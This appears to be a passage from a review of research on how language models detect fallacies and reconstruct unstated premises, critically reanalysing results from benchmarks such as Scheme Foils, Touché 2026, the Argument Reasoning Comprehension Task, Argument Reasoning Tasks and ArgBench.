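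Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023), in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, were among the first to test models on acceptable and fallacious uses of the same scheme. They wrote one acceptable and one fallacious argument for each of seven schemes. In one pair, both arguments attack someone's character. The acceptable argument is that we should doubt a student's claim that someone else copied the student's work, because the student has cheated on several exams. The fallacious one is that we should doubt a chief executive's sales report because of a drink-driving conviction from college.

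The researchers fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on a larger corpus of fallacies and tested it alongside GPT-4, which they only prompted. Each model did two tasks. In one, it classified an argument as a fallacy or not, and in the other, it chose among four fallacies and "none". In the table, a model separates a pair if it classifies only the fallacious argument as a fallacy.

| Model | Macro F1 for detection on the corpus | Pairs separated, fallacy or not | Pairs separated, naming the type |
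|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.51 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

Random guessing would label both arguments correctly in about two of the seven pairs. Only GPT-4, with five, did clearly better, and seven pairs are too few to rank the models reliably. Still, the models' order on the pairs was the reverse of their order on the corpus. RoBERTa was far ahead on the corpus, but when it had only two answers to choose from, it called nearly all the new arguments fallacies. GPT-4 was close to random guessing on the corpus but did much better on the pairs.

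The make-up of the corpus may explain part of RoBERTa's lead there. All 1,650 acceptable examples in the corpus came from Reddit, while 402 of the 1,038 fallacies came from US presidential debates. A trained model could therefore identify many of the fallacies just by recognising the language of a debate.

GPT-4 caught all seven fallacies, both when it only had to say whether an argument was a fallacy and when it had to name the fallacy. Its only errors were false alarms, two in the first task and five in the second. At least one of these is debatable. In that argument, a car salesman recommends petrol cars as more reliable but drives an electric one, and the conclusion is that the salesman's case for petrol cars is not valid. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence count the argument as acceptable. But the salesman's choice of car is at most a reason for suspicion, and many readers would agree with GPT-4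 that the argument is a fallacy.

### Building the arguments that the datasets lack

Singh and colleagues tried to explain why detectors with low false-positive rates might still fail on such pairs. They began with the errors that ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, made on CoCoLoFa's test set after training on that dataset. When it mislabelled a fallacy, it answered "none" 76.9 per cent of the time and otherwise named a different fallacy. They conclude that the model can classify fallacies but not detect them. The errors suggest this, but doubtful labels could produce the same pattern, since the two linguists also disagreed mostly about whether a fallacy was present.

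Two annotators then examined samples from the no-fallacy classes of four datasets, including Argotario, which comes from an online game about fallacies. They looked for matched arguments, meaning acceptable arguments that use the same scheme as one of the fallacies.

| Dataset | Items examined | Matched arguments | Other arguments | Not arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | 30 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
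| Reddit comments | 30 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| MAFALDA | 63 | 1 | 29 | 33 |
| Argotario | 60 | 0 | 21 | 39 |
| Total | 183 | 3 | 95 | 85 |

Only 3 of the 183 items were matched arguments. The samples are small, and the annotators agreed less on this category than on the others, so the true share could be several times higher. Even then, these arguments would have little effect on a reported false-positive rate, so flagging every appeal to an expert, good or bad, would barely lower a model's score.

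The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing arguments. For each fallacious comment, it wrote two new ones on the same topic, at about the same length and in the same casual style. If the original was the appeal to a talk-show host, they might look like this:

| Version | Invented example | Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A talk-show host says the Arctic will keep losing ice. | expert opinion, used badly |
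| Matched argument | A climatologist says the Arctic will keep losing ice. | expert opinion, used well |
| Control | Decades of satellite records show the ice shrinking, so the trend is probably real. | generalisation from a sample, used well |

The real versions shared less wording than these, because the researchers told Gemini to write each argument from scratch. A DeepSeek model then removed any argument that did not fit its instructions, leaving 655 matched arguments and 738 controls based on CoCoLoFa. The researchers released these and a similar set based on Reddit as Scheme Foils.

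ModernBERT flagged 16.6 per cent of CoCoLoFa's ordinary no-fallacy comments as fallacious, and 58.9 per cent of the matched arguments. When the researchers trained it on Reddit comments instead and tested it on Reddit material, the figures were 5.7 and 62.0 per cent.

These rates would mean little if the matched arguments were really fallacies, so three people who had not seen the classifier's answers checked 72 of them and judged 67 acceptable. Of the 53 CoCoLoFa arguments they judged acceptable, the classifier had flagged 30 (57 per cent) as fallacious, so mislabelled arguments explain almost none of the gap.

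### Why the controls are stronger evidence than the raw rates

The jump from 16.6 to 58.9 per cent has several possible explanations. Crowd workers wrote the ordinary comments and Gemini wrote the matched arguments, so the classifier may have reacted to machine-written prose. Carefully constructed arguments may also be harder to judge than loose opinions. A different prompt or generator could have produced a rate of 40 or 70 per cent.

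The controls also came from Gemini and covered the same topics. If style or general difficulty caused the flags, a control written to replace an appeal to authority should get the label "appeal to authority" about as often as a matched argument does. But the classifier gave only 0.4 per cent of controls the label of the original fallacy, and it gave that label to matched arguments 40.9 percentage points more often. It labelled 85.9 per cent of controls with the fallacy that corresponds to the scheme they used, so the label clearly followed the scheme.

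The two sets differ in more than scheme, although Singh and colleagues say that is the only difference. Gemini's instructions for the controls required that a reader be able to identify the new scheme, while those for the matched arguments stressed a natural tone. DeepSeek also did not check whether the controls passed their critical questions, and a separate group of three people judged only 31 of 40 controls acceptable. These differences may help explain why the classifier flagged 93.5 per cent of the controls but only 58.9 per cent of the matched arguments. They don't explain why it almost never labelled a control as the original fallacy.

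The experiment gives weaker evidence that the classifier ignores whether an argument uses its scheme correctly. The classifier correctly named roughly 80 per cent of the real fallacies in CoCoLoFa, judging by its overall accuracy of about 81 per cent, but it gave those same names to only about 41 per cent of the matched arguments. Either the better reasoning in the matched arguments or Gemini's style could explain the difference. The controls can't settle which, because they test only whether the label depends on the scheme.

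Some evidence also comes from text not written for the experiment. The researchers searched the existing no-fallacy classes for more matched arguments. Including the three from the samples, they had 13 that the annotators confirmed. The classifier flagged 7 of these, compared with 21 of 110 other arguments and 5 of 85 items that weren't arguments. Thirteen is a small number, but the result is in the same direction as the one from the constructed set.

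A detector in use would wrongly flag 59 per cent of acceptable arguments only if all of them were matched arguments. If matched arguments make up only 3 per cent of the acceptable ones, the overall rate stays close to 17 per cent. If they make up half, it rises to about 38 per cent, and precision in the earlier illustration falls from 0.34 to 0.19. Singh and colleagues dismiss how often such arguments occur in use as beside the point. That is fair when judging whether a model reasons about arguments, but their share matters a great deal when deciding whether to use a detector. It is probably much higher in science reporting, which constantly cites experts, than in a comment thread.

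A simpler way to build a test is to change a fallacious argument just enough to make it acceptable, for example by replacing "talk-show host" with "climatologist". Navyansh Singh, one of the three researchers, used such counterfactual data in an earlier 2026 paper, *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, and found that detectors persistently tended to flag the corrected arguments. The later study avoids small edits because a detector might flag an edited argument for words left over from the original, as with the word-cue shortcuts in argument identification. That matters more for explaining the error than for finding it, because a detector that flags both versions has failed to answer the critical question, whatever caused the flag.

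### Large models and the wording of the question

Singh and colleagues gave the same constructed arguments to three large models that they had not trained on any of the datasets. The prompt listed eight fallacies, and the models had to choose one of them or "none".

| Model | Ordinary comments flagged | Matched arguments flagged | Extra use of the original fallacy's name, compared with controls |
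|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 16.6% | 58.9% | 40.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 45.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.5 points |

Qwen's results show why the controls were needed. The model gave matched arguments the name of the original fallacy far more often than it gave that name to the controls, which were ordinary comments. This suggests that sharing a fallacy's scheme affected its answers, even though it flagged both groups almost equally often.

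The effect was weaker in Claude Sonnet 5 than in the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. This may mean that more capable models' judgments depend more on whether an argument uses its scheme correctly, but two models from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

The results also depended on the question. When the prompt asked only for a yes or no on whether the argument committed a logical fallacy, all three models flagged matched arguments less often than ordinary comments. The difference was 7.7 points for Sonnet, 33.2 for Haiku and 25.6 for Qwen. This is probably because ordinary comments often contain weak reasoning that fits none of the eight listed fallacies, which a model can flag with a "yes" but has to label "none" when choosing from the list. GPT-4 similarly did better on the hand-made pairs when it did not have to name a fallacy.

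This reversal weakens the claim that large models merely recognise schemes, since they may have detected that the matched arguments were better. But it doesn't show that they can detect fallacies. Each model gave 1,710 answers per prompt, which equals the number of matched arguments, controls and ordinary test comments combined. The researchers therefore appear not to have tested these models on any of the original fallacies. Without those answers, we can't tell whether Sonnet would flag the talk-show host's argument more often than the climatologist's.

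The models also had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, limited answers to 64 tokens (short pieces of text) and asked for only the label. Checking a critical question takes at least one intermediate step, in this case working out what the source is an expert on. The experiment therefore measures how well the models label arguments without that kind of step-by-step work, and they might do considerably better if allowed to reason first.

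### A competition with harder acceptable arguments

The 2026 Touché competition included a task on fallacies as well as the one on identifying arguments. According to Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), the organisers took arguments from Reddit and chose each acceptable one because its reasoning resembled a particular fallacy. For example, an acceptable appeal to authority would appear alongside fallacious appeals to authority.

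Teams could use two versions of the text. The base version rewrites each comment so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the thread. In the organisers' example, the writer calls the whole Honda brand overrated because a friend's Honda died at 80,000 miles and the writer's own needed major repairs. The enhanced version makes the fallacy explicit, in this example by adding that two cars are all the proof anyone needs and that every Honda ever made is the same. The organisers knew the correct labels when they produced the enhanced version.

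The official results from Touché (2026) rank the two versions separately. The table shows selected entries for detection.

| Entry | Text | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| llm-court-01, by the team grtsh | base | 0.807 |
| st1-base, by uzhcl-for-the-win | base | 0.751 |
| RoBERTa-large, by veritas | base | 0.737 |
| Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, by helium | base | 0.736 |
| Organisers' language-model baseline | base | 0.460 |
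| Seals-NLP, by the team of that name | enhanced | 0.957 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies, by nit-agartala-nlp-team | enhanced | 0.875 |

The high scores on enhanced text are weak evidence that systems can detect fallacies. A simple program that uses only word frequencies scored 0.875, well above the best system's score on the base text. The rewriting must have introduced words that reveal the label, such as "every single" in the Honda example. Testers therefore have reason to disregard the 0.957 when judging how well systems handle real arguments.

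On the base text, the winning entry caught 78 per cent of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the acceptable arguments as fallacious. Its precision on fallacies was 0.82, but that figure depends on about half of the test arguments being fallacious. If only a tenth were, the same rates would give a precision of about 0.34, close to the figure in the second row of the earlier illustration. The organisers' baseline flagged 77 per cent of both the fallacies and the acceptable arguments, so it could not tell them apart.

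The competition also supports the view that detection can be harder than classification. The team uzhcl-for-the-win scored 0.751 on detection, which has two possible answers, and 0.859 on classification, which has eight. The winner of the detection task did worse on classification, at 0.638, but 27 of its 115 answers there were missing or invalid and counted as wrong.

Singh and colleagues tested their CoCoLoFa-trained classifier on all 473 acceptable arguments in the Touché dataset. It flagged 26.2 per cent of them as fallacious. It also flagged 16.3 per cent of the no-fallacy comments in the Reddit dataset that the Touché arguments came from, and 42.9 per cent of the matched arguments that Gemini wrote for Reddit. Arguments that resemble fallacies therefore cause more false alarms, though the Touché arguments caused fewer than Gemini's.

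But when the classifier flagged a Touché argument, it named the fallacy the argument resembled in only 15.1 per cent of cases. Picking one of the eight names at random would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. A classifier that simply recognised schemes should have scored much higher. The organisers may have judged resemblance by something other than the scheme, or schemes may be harder to recognise in Reddit comments than in arguments that Gemini wrote to display them. Either way, the clearest evidence for scheme recognition comes from constructed arguments, and the one large set of human arguments gives it little support.

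### Resisting a fallacy

A model that can spot a fallacy might still be persuaded by one. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with LoFa, a set of 1,952 factual questions and 19,492 fallacious arguments for wrong answers. A model must first answer the question correctly and reject the wrong answer when it is given without an argument. It then faces up to three fallacious arguments. On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters avoided the wrong answer in 77.2 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 89.5 per cent. Llama's figure was only 29.4 per cent for equivocation, which uses a word in two senses. Both are older models. The arguments also used invented facts, so a model may have been persuaded by false evidence rather than bad reasoning. A tester could separate the two by presenting the same invented facts in an argument that passes its critical questions.

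## Supplying a missing step in an argument

The passage about charging cars assumes, without saying so, that less traffic is worth what drivers would pay. An argument that leaves a premise or its conclusion unstated is called an enthymeme, a term that goes back to Aristotle. According to *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), the definition of an enthymeme as a syllogism with one statement missing lasted well into modern logic. That definition fits everyday arguments poorly, because people offer loose sets of reasons, and a reason usually supports a claim only as long as nothing counts against it.

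Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give the example of someone who says that the forecast predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella. The premise (r) does not logically entail the claim (u), but r together with "if r, then u" does. Adding such a conditional has limited value because it makes any argument valid, good or bad. Adding "if a television chef says that drivers would take the bus, then they would" makes an argument that relies on the chef's word valid but no better. A more useful premise explains why the claim follows, such as "it is bad to get wet".

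Supplying a missing step tests more than labelling does. A model can often label one statement as support for another just by checking that both take the same side. To supply the assumption that links them, it has to identify why one supports the other, in this case why less traffic would matter to the decision.

### Choosing between two assumptions

Annotators who fill such gaps freely write very different things, which makes their answers hard to score. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, therefore turned the task into a choice between two statements. They call the unstated assumption a warrant, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. One option is the warrant that connects the reason to the claim. The other would connect the same reason to the opposite claim. An invented item might look like this:

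| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The city should charge cars to enter the centre. |
| Reason | A charge would cut traffic there. |
| Correct warrant | Less traffic is worth the cost to drivers. |
| Alternative | Less traffic is not worth the cost to drivers. |

The correct warrant doesn't have to be true. In one item, the claim is that marijuana is not a gateway drug, and the reason is that milk isn't one either, although most people drink it as children. The correct warrant is that milk is similar to marijuana, because the author has to assume this for the comparison to work. A model that picked the more sensible statement would get this item wrong.

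The arguments came from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates. Crowd workers first wrote the alternative, an assumption under which the reason would support the opposite claim. Workers later changed that assumption as little as possible so that it supported the original claim. The resulting dataset has 1,970 items, including 444 in the test set.

The researchers gave 173 people ten questions each. Participants averaged 79.8 per cent, and those with extensive training in reasoning or argumentation averaged 90.9 per cent. Familiarity with the topic made no significant difference. The best neural network the researchers tried scored 56 per cent, while guessing would score 50.

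### How BERT came close to people

Two years later, BERT reached 77 per cent in the best of 20 training runs, with a median of 71.2 per cent. Niven and Kao (2019), who reported the result in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised by it because BERT had no obvious source for the knowledge that the task requires. They compared the best score with the human average of 79.8 per cent, which they describe as the score of untrained people, although it covers all 173 participants.

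Niven and Kao then looked for words that predicted the correct answer. In 64 per cent of all items, "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was correct 61 per cent of the time. The way workers wrote the items probably caused this, since the easiest way to reverse the first statement is to negate it. On the test items alone, however, the warrant with "not" was correct only 52 per cent of the time, so this word can't explain BERT's score by itself. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are".

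Better evidence came from retraining BERT with parts of the argument missing.

| What BERT received | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and both warrants | 77.0% | 71.2% |
| Both warrants only | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Reason and both warrants | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| Claim and both warrants | 73.2% | 50.3% |
| Everything, on the mirrored test set | 53.3% | 50.5% |

With only the two warrants, there is no argument to understand, yet BERT still did almost as well as with the full item.

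The mirrored test set removes this advantage. For each item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. In the copy of the invented item, the claim is that the city should not charge cars, and the correct warrant is that less traffic is not worth the cost. Each warrant is correct once and wrong once, so its wording no longer predicts the answer. A model that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant both times and score exactly 50 per cent. BERT averaged 50.4 per cent on the mirrored set.

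Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair reading of how BERT, trained on 1,210 items, solved this task. The conclusion doesn't extend to a large model that is only prompted, because it hasn't been trained on those items to prefer warrants with "not", unless the dataset was in its training text.

More recent models have done well on the original test set. *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid* (Ku, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.3 per cent accuracy for GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt and no solved examples, about the same as the human average. When two copies of the model each chose a warrant and then debated until they agreed, accuracy rose to 86.9 per cent. The debate corrected 49 of the single model's wrong answers and changed 15 of its correct answers to wrong ones. When each copy had to defend an assigned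 side, accuracy fell to about 70 per cent.

A small model can also do this task fairly well. In *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, Feng and Bikakis (2026) used a general-purpose model that estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another. It picked the warrant that, together with the reason, best supported the claim, and was right 70 per cent of the time. Their own method, which translates the statements into logical formulas, was right 51 per cent of the time, or 54 per cent with half credit for ties.

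These studies used the original items, so the models could have relied on the warrants alone. A prompted model might, for instance, choose whichever warrant is more plausible on its own. A tester can easily check for this by also running the mirrored set, and by running the original set with the claim and reason removed.

### Questions made from mapped arguments

The warrant task has only one kind of gap. Gemechu and colleagues cover many more in their Argument Reasoning Tasks dataset, which has 112,212 multiple-choice questions based on seven corpora, including student essays, medical abstracts, computer graphics papers, US election debates and *Question Time*. They searched the annotators' maps for four structures and blanked out parts of them.

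| Structure | How the statements connect | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | one supports a second, which supports a third | Some drivers would take the bus, so a charge would cut traffic, so the city should introduce one. |
| Linked | two premises support a conclusion only together | A charge would cut traffic, and less traffic is worth the cost, so the city should introduce one. |
| Convergent | two premises support a conclusion separately | The city should introduce a charge because it would cut traffic, and also because it would pay for trams. |
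| Divergent | one premise supports two conclusions | A charge would cut traffic, so buses would run faster and the air would be cleaner. |

A warrant fits the linked structure, since it supports the claim only in combination with the reason.

The sixteen tasks differ in what the model has to find. In the serial example, this might be the final conclusion, the first premise or the step in between. The researchers chose the wrong options at random from the rest of the argument, leaving out any that would also be correct.

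These questions differ from the warrant task because the example prompts in the paper include the full text of the argument, and the piece missing from the map is still in that text. In one, the model reads a comment about airport delays and has to pick, from five statements in it, the one that another statement supports. This is closer to identifying relations than to supplying something the author left out, although questions about two or more steps at once are harder than judging a single pair.

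GPT-4o had the best average results. Gemechu and colleagues report that its F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged about 54 on serial tasks, 50 on linked, 53 on convergent and 27 on divergent. Simple averages of the corpus scores in their results table are 59, 58, 44 and 28, and the paper does not explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1's simple averages are 53, 53, 37 and 23.

### Whether the models did worse than chance

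Gemechu and colleagues say that on slightly harder structures the models "perform worse than a random baseline", which they set at 20 per cent. That is correct for choosing one answer from five. But five of the sixteen tasks ask for two answers. For these, the example prompts give a separate list of five options for each answer, so a model that guesses will get both right only 4 per cent of the time:

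1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25 = 0.04

This assumes that a half-right answer earns nothing, which the detailed results support. When models had to find two intermediate conclusions in *Question Time*, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 2.16 per cent and Mistral 0.51 per cent. With 787 questions, those scores correspond to exactly 17 and 4 correct answers. The other scores of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on this task also correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, whereas many would not if half-right answers had earned half a mark.

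The next table averages GPT-4o's scores over the corpora and compares them with the appropriate chance level.

| Structure | What the model had to find | Chance | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | a conclusion one step away | 20 | 74 |
| Serial | the final conclusion of a two-step chain | 20 | 53 |
| Serial | two intermediate conclusions | 4 | 31 |
| Linked | one of the two premises | 20 | 73 |
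| Linked | both premises | 4 | 47 |
| Convergent | one of the two premises | 20 | 45 |
| Convergent | both premises | 4 | 32 |
| Convergent | a second chain to the same conclusion | 4 | 29 |
| Divergent | one of the two conclusions | 20 | 35 |
| Divergent | both conclusions | 4 | 16 |

GPT-4o's averages are all well above chance. The correction also changes how to interpret the paper's comparison of model sizes, which used the task of finding both convergent premises. Llama 3.1 scored 10 with 70 billion parameters and 19 with 405 billion, GPT-4o scored 32, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 42. The larger Llama model's score is more than four times the chance level, although Gemechu and colleagues say it did worse than random guessing. If o1-preview's two answers were independent, its score would mean it got each right about 65 per cent of the time (0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42).

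Some scores are below 4 per cent. On the essays, Llama with 70 billion parameters never found a second chain to the same conclusion. Guessing would get about 131 of the 3,279 questions listed in the paper right. A score of zero therefore suggests unusable output, such as one number where the prompt asked for two, and not just poor reasoning.

Scores near zero on questions with a single answer need a different explanation. In the divergent tasks, every score for the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models is a multiple of 0.2. Dividing the number of correct answers by 500 would produce this pattern, but none of the corpora has 500 questions for any divergent task. The table shows what that division would mean for Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters on the task of finding the premise that two conclusions share.

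| Corpus | Questions | Reported score | Correct answers, if out of 500 | Share of the actual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on debt collection | 11 | 1.8 | 9 | 82% |
| Medical abstracts | 48 | 1.4 | 7 | 15% |
| US election debates | 106 | 16.2 | 81 | 76% |
| Scientific papers | 184 | 14.8 | 74 | 40% |
| *Question Time* | 386 | 40.4 | 202 | 52% |

The paper doesn't mention such a calculation, so this is an inference from the printed numbers. But it would explain why these models score so low on the smallest sets, and none of their divergent scores exceeds what it would allow. If it is right, many of the lowest scores on divergent arguments reflect how few questions there were.

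The same problem may explain why several models scored only between 0 and 0.6 on the serial tasks for MTC, a corpus of short texts. These texts have only about five components each, which is usually too few to supply a given premise, a correct answer and four wrong ones. Several other scores on this corpus are exactly 33.33, so they may be based on as few as three questions.

GPT-4o's scores don't fit the division by 500. It scored below 20 in only five of its 65 results on single-answer questions. Four of those came from the sets of 11 and 48 questions, where a few answers make a large difference. The fifth was 3.5 on MTC, for finding one convergent premise when given the other. On the same corpus, it scored 17.7 when it had to find both. A model should not do worse when given half the answer, so this result probably reflects the scoring or the choice of questions.

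### Why scientific papers looked easy

On the scientific papers, GPT-4o scored 90 on serial, 86 on convergent and 41 on divergent tasks. (The paper's text gives the 86 as a score for linked arguments, but the results table lists it under convergent, and this corpus has no linked questions.) Gemechu and colleagues attribute the high scores to wrong options that are easy to exclude. A scientific paper has 324 components on average, compared with averages of 5 to 26 in the other corpora. Wrong options drawn at random from a whole paper are often about a different subject, so a model can exclude them on that basis. For example, if a premise is about the speed of a rendering method, a model can easily reject an option about how the researchers recruited volunteers.

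Easy options are a plausible explanation for GPT-4o's result, but they should have helped every model, and the others gained much less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 57 on serial tasks from the papers, compared with 62 on the comments about debt collection and 60 on the election debates. Qwen with 72 billion parameters also did slightly better on those two corpora than on the papers. GPT-4o may have coped better with very long prompts, or it may have known some of the papers. A tester could find out whether the options matter by taking the wrong ones only from the same paragraph as the correct answer and comparing the scores.

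### Writing the missing step

Gemechu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write the missing component itself. Two doctoral students judged its answers on 95 items. An answer could differ from the original as long as it was relevant and served the right function in the argument. GPT-4o's F1 was 25.8, and the judges agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.44).

In most of the failures, the model copied a statement from the argument or joined several together. Asked what connects less traffic to the case for a charge, such a model might repeat that some drivers would take the bus. The researchers see this as further evidence that language models rely on surface patterns. This result is more relevant to enthymemes than the multiple-choice scores are, because an unstated premise can't be copied from the text. But it comes from one model and 95 items, so the true figure could easily be 17 or 35. The drop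 from the multiple-choice scores also comes partly from the format, since a guess has a one-in-five chance of being right with five options and almost none with a blank space.

Models can also supply premises that an argument doesn't need. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs arguments, including their implicit premises, in a form that a logic program can check. In 32.2 per cent of the reconstructions, some premises played no part in proving the conclusion. The system now uses the logic program to remove them.

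Automatic scoring of written premises is a weak substitute for human judges. *ArgBench* includes four tasks in which a model writes a warrant, and scores each answer by how close its meaning is to that of a reference answer. "Less traffic is worth the cost" and "Less traffic is not worth the cost" support opposite conclusions, but would probably get similar scores because they share nearly all their words.

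### Evidence from newer models

The published scores on the Argument Reasoning Tasks are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how well newer models do on comparable tasks.

Feng and Bikakis built three more two-option tasks from existing corpora. In one, the model has to choose the evidence that supports a claim, and in the other two it has to choose the claim that a set of premises supports. They checked the items by having GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum reasoning setting, judge whether each option was supported. It judged the correct option to be supported on 189 (96 per cent) of the 197 items where it had not accidentally been shown the answer. One of the researchers reviewed and confirmed its judgements. The small entailment model scored between 71 and 80 per cent on the three tasks.

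The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.6 was allowed to answer "both", which it did for 25 of the full 200 items. If it had been forced to choose, its accuracy would have been between 84 and 98 per cent, depending on its guesses for the items where it had not settled on one option. Those 25 items also suggest a weakness in the tests, because a wrong option taken from the same debate may be a reasonable answer too. Gemechu and colleagues took their wrong options from the same argument and relied on the annotators' maps to exclude correct ones, so some of their models' errors may also have been defensible.

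*Premise Recovery in Software Design* (2026) tested how well models find the premises behind software design decisions. GLM-5.3 had the best F1, 0.80. Eleven of the premises shared few words with the decisions they supported. A program that matched words found none of these, while Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters found about eight on average. Models found a smaller share of implicit premises than of stated ones in 17 of the 18 set-ups, but the size of that gap is uncertain because the test had only 16 implicit premises.

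## How prompts, step-by-step reasoning and training change results across tasks

Most of the results so far come from separate experiments with different models, prompts and scoring rules, so they can't show whether a prompt that helps with one task also helps with another. *ArgBench*, by Yamen Ajjour and three colleagues, tests the same eleven models with the same three kinds of prompt on 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets. Ten of the models have public weights, and the eleventh is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025.

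The benchmark groups its tasks into five skills. Mining has 16 tasks, which cover components, roles and relations. Perspective has six, including stance and whether two arguments make the same point. Quality has nine, in which the model rates an argument or picks the better of two. Reasoning has five, of which three cover fallacies, one covers argumentation schemes, and one is the task from the previous section of choosing between two warrants. Generation has ten, in which the model writes text such as a counterargument.

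The zero-shot prompt defines the task, and the few-shot prompt adds four solved examples chosen at random. The chain-of-thought prompt has no examples but includes an instruction to think step by step and to put "Output:" before the answer. The table shows three of the strongest models. It gives macro F1, averaged over their tasks, for the first four skills and a text similarity score for generation.

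| Model and prompt | Reasoning | Mining | Perspective | Quality | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 0.556 | 0.536 | 0.607 | 0.440 | 0.849 |
| GPT-4.1, few-shot | 0.560 | 0.597 | 0.664 | 0.477 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4.1, chain-of-thought | 0.465 | 0.542 | 0.603 | 0.436 | 0.840 |
| Llama-3.3-70b, zero-shot | 0.524 | 0.490 | 0.552 | 0.419 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.3-70b, few-shot | 0.526 | 0.527 | 0.620 | 0.418 | 0.844 |
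| Llama-3.3-70b, chain-of-thought | 0.396 | 0.460 | 0.531 | 0.439 | 0.819 |
| Qwen3-32b, zero-shot | 0.484 | 0.415 | 0.533 | 0.394 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3-32b, few-shot | 0.495 | 0.501 | 0.588 | 0.422 | 0.843 |
| Qwen3-32b, chain-of-thought | 0.358 | 0.450 | 0.552 | 0.430 | 0.820 |

Scores vary widely between the tasks behind these averages. Llama's few-shot reasoning score of 0.526 is the average of 0.91 for choosing warrants, 0.87 for spotting personal attacks, 0.51 for naming one of 13 fallacies, 0.26 for naming schemes and 0.08 for marking fallacies in debate transcripts. The last score is so low largely because the task requires exact boundaries. The 0.91 is close to the average accuracy of people with extensive training in reasoning, but the test used the original warrant items, so the wording of the warrants may have given away some answers.

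Examples helped these three models most on mining and perspective tasks and hardly at all on reasoning tasks. This would make sense if examples mainly show a model which labels the annotators used and how they applied them. Examples can also make results worse. When Llama classified the first of two arguments as better or worse than the second, it chose "better" 49 per cent of the time without examples and 76 per cent with them. On one of the three ranking datasets, its F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.37.

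### Why step-by-step answers scored lower

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the reasoning scores of seven of the eleven models, and the three strongest lost the most. The researchers conclude that step-by-step techniques are inadequate for recognising patterns and gaps in arguments, but their own error analysis points to a different explanation.

The analysis of Qwen3-32b, Llama-3.3-70b and Mistral-22b found three sources of error: reasoning that never reached an answer, ignored output formats and difficulty with emotional language. Of these, only the difficulty with emotional language is clearly about understanding arguments.

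Qwen failed to finish on 2,299 of the 2,953 reasoning items, or 78 per cent. On most tasks, a model had only 300 tokens, or about 225 words, for its steps and its answer. Even a correct answer, which identified a hasty generalisation about a weather forecaster, took about 165 words. In another item, a student demands an A for having studied during a grandmother's funeral and turned down a heart transplant. Qwen's response included the correct label, appeal to emotion, but went on to discuss other fallacies until it ran out of tokens. Weak reasoning may also have contributed, and a larger limit would show whether Qwen would have settled on the right answer.

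The scoring program gave each unfinished answer a random label. Suppose a model is right 85 per cent of the time on a task with two equally common answers, and that 78 per cent of its answers become random:

0.22 × 0.85 + 0.78 × 0.50 = 0.58

Qwen's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.67 on warrants and from 0.83 to 0.64 on personal attacks, so unfinished answers could account for the whole loss on both. Unfinished answers also lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores, because the score of a model already close to guessing can't fall much further. Marking fallacies in debates had a much higher limit of 2,048 tokens, and it was the only reasoning task on which Qwen's score rose, from 0.06 to 0.13.

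Llama's losses also seem to come from how its answers were formatted and scored, though the evidence is less direct. About half of its decline came from the warrant task, where F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.55, close to guessing. F1 on personal attacks stayed at about 0.86. The researchers report that Llama sometimes left out the "Output:" marker or never stated a final label, but only with chain-of-thought prompts. The scoring program looked for a label near the beginning or end of a response before it looked for the marker. A response that began by discussing "Warrant 1" might therefore have counted as a choice of warrant 1, even if the model later preferred the other.

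The evidence about emotional language consists of a few examples, and the labels in two of them are debatable. One is the argument that there must be objective right and wrong, because otherwise torturing babies for fun could be right. The gold label is appeal to emotion, but Llama labeled it a false dilemma, which is at least as good a description. In the other, "lousy people" are blamed for homeless pets. Mistral labeled this a fallacy of relevance, a category that includes appeals to emotion in many textbooks. The models also read the same emotional language when they answered directly, so it can explain a lower score only if writing out the steps made them handle it worse, which the paper doesn't test.

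The researchers did not analyse GPT-4.1's errors, so the cause of its fall from 0.556 to 0.465 is unknown. GPT-4.1 had the same token limits as the other models.

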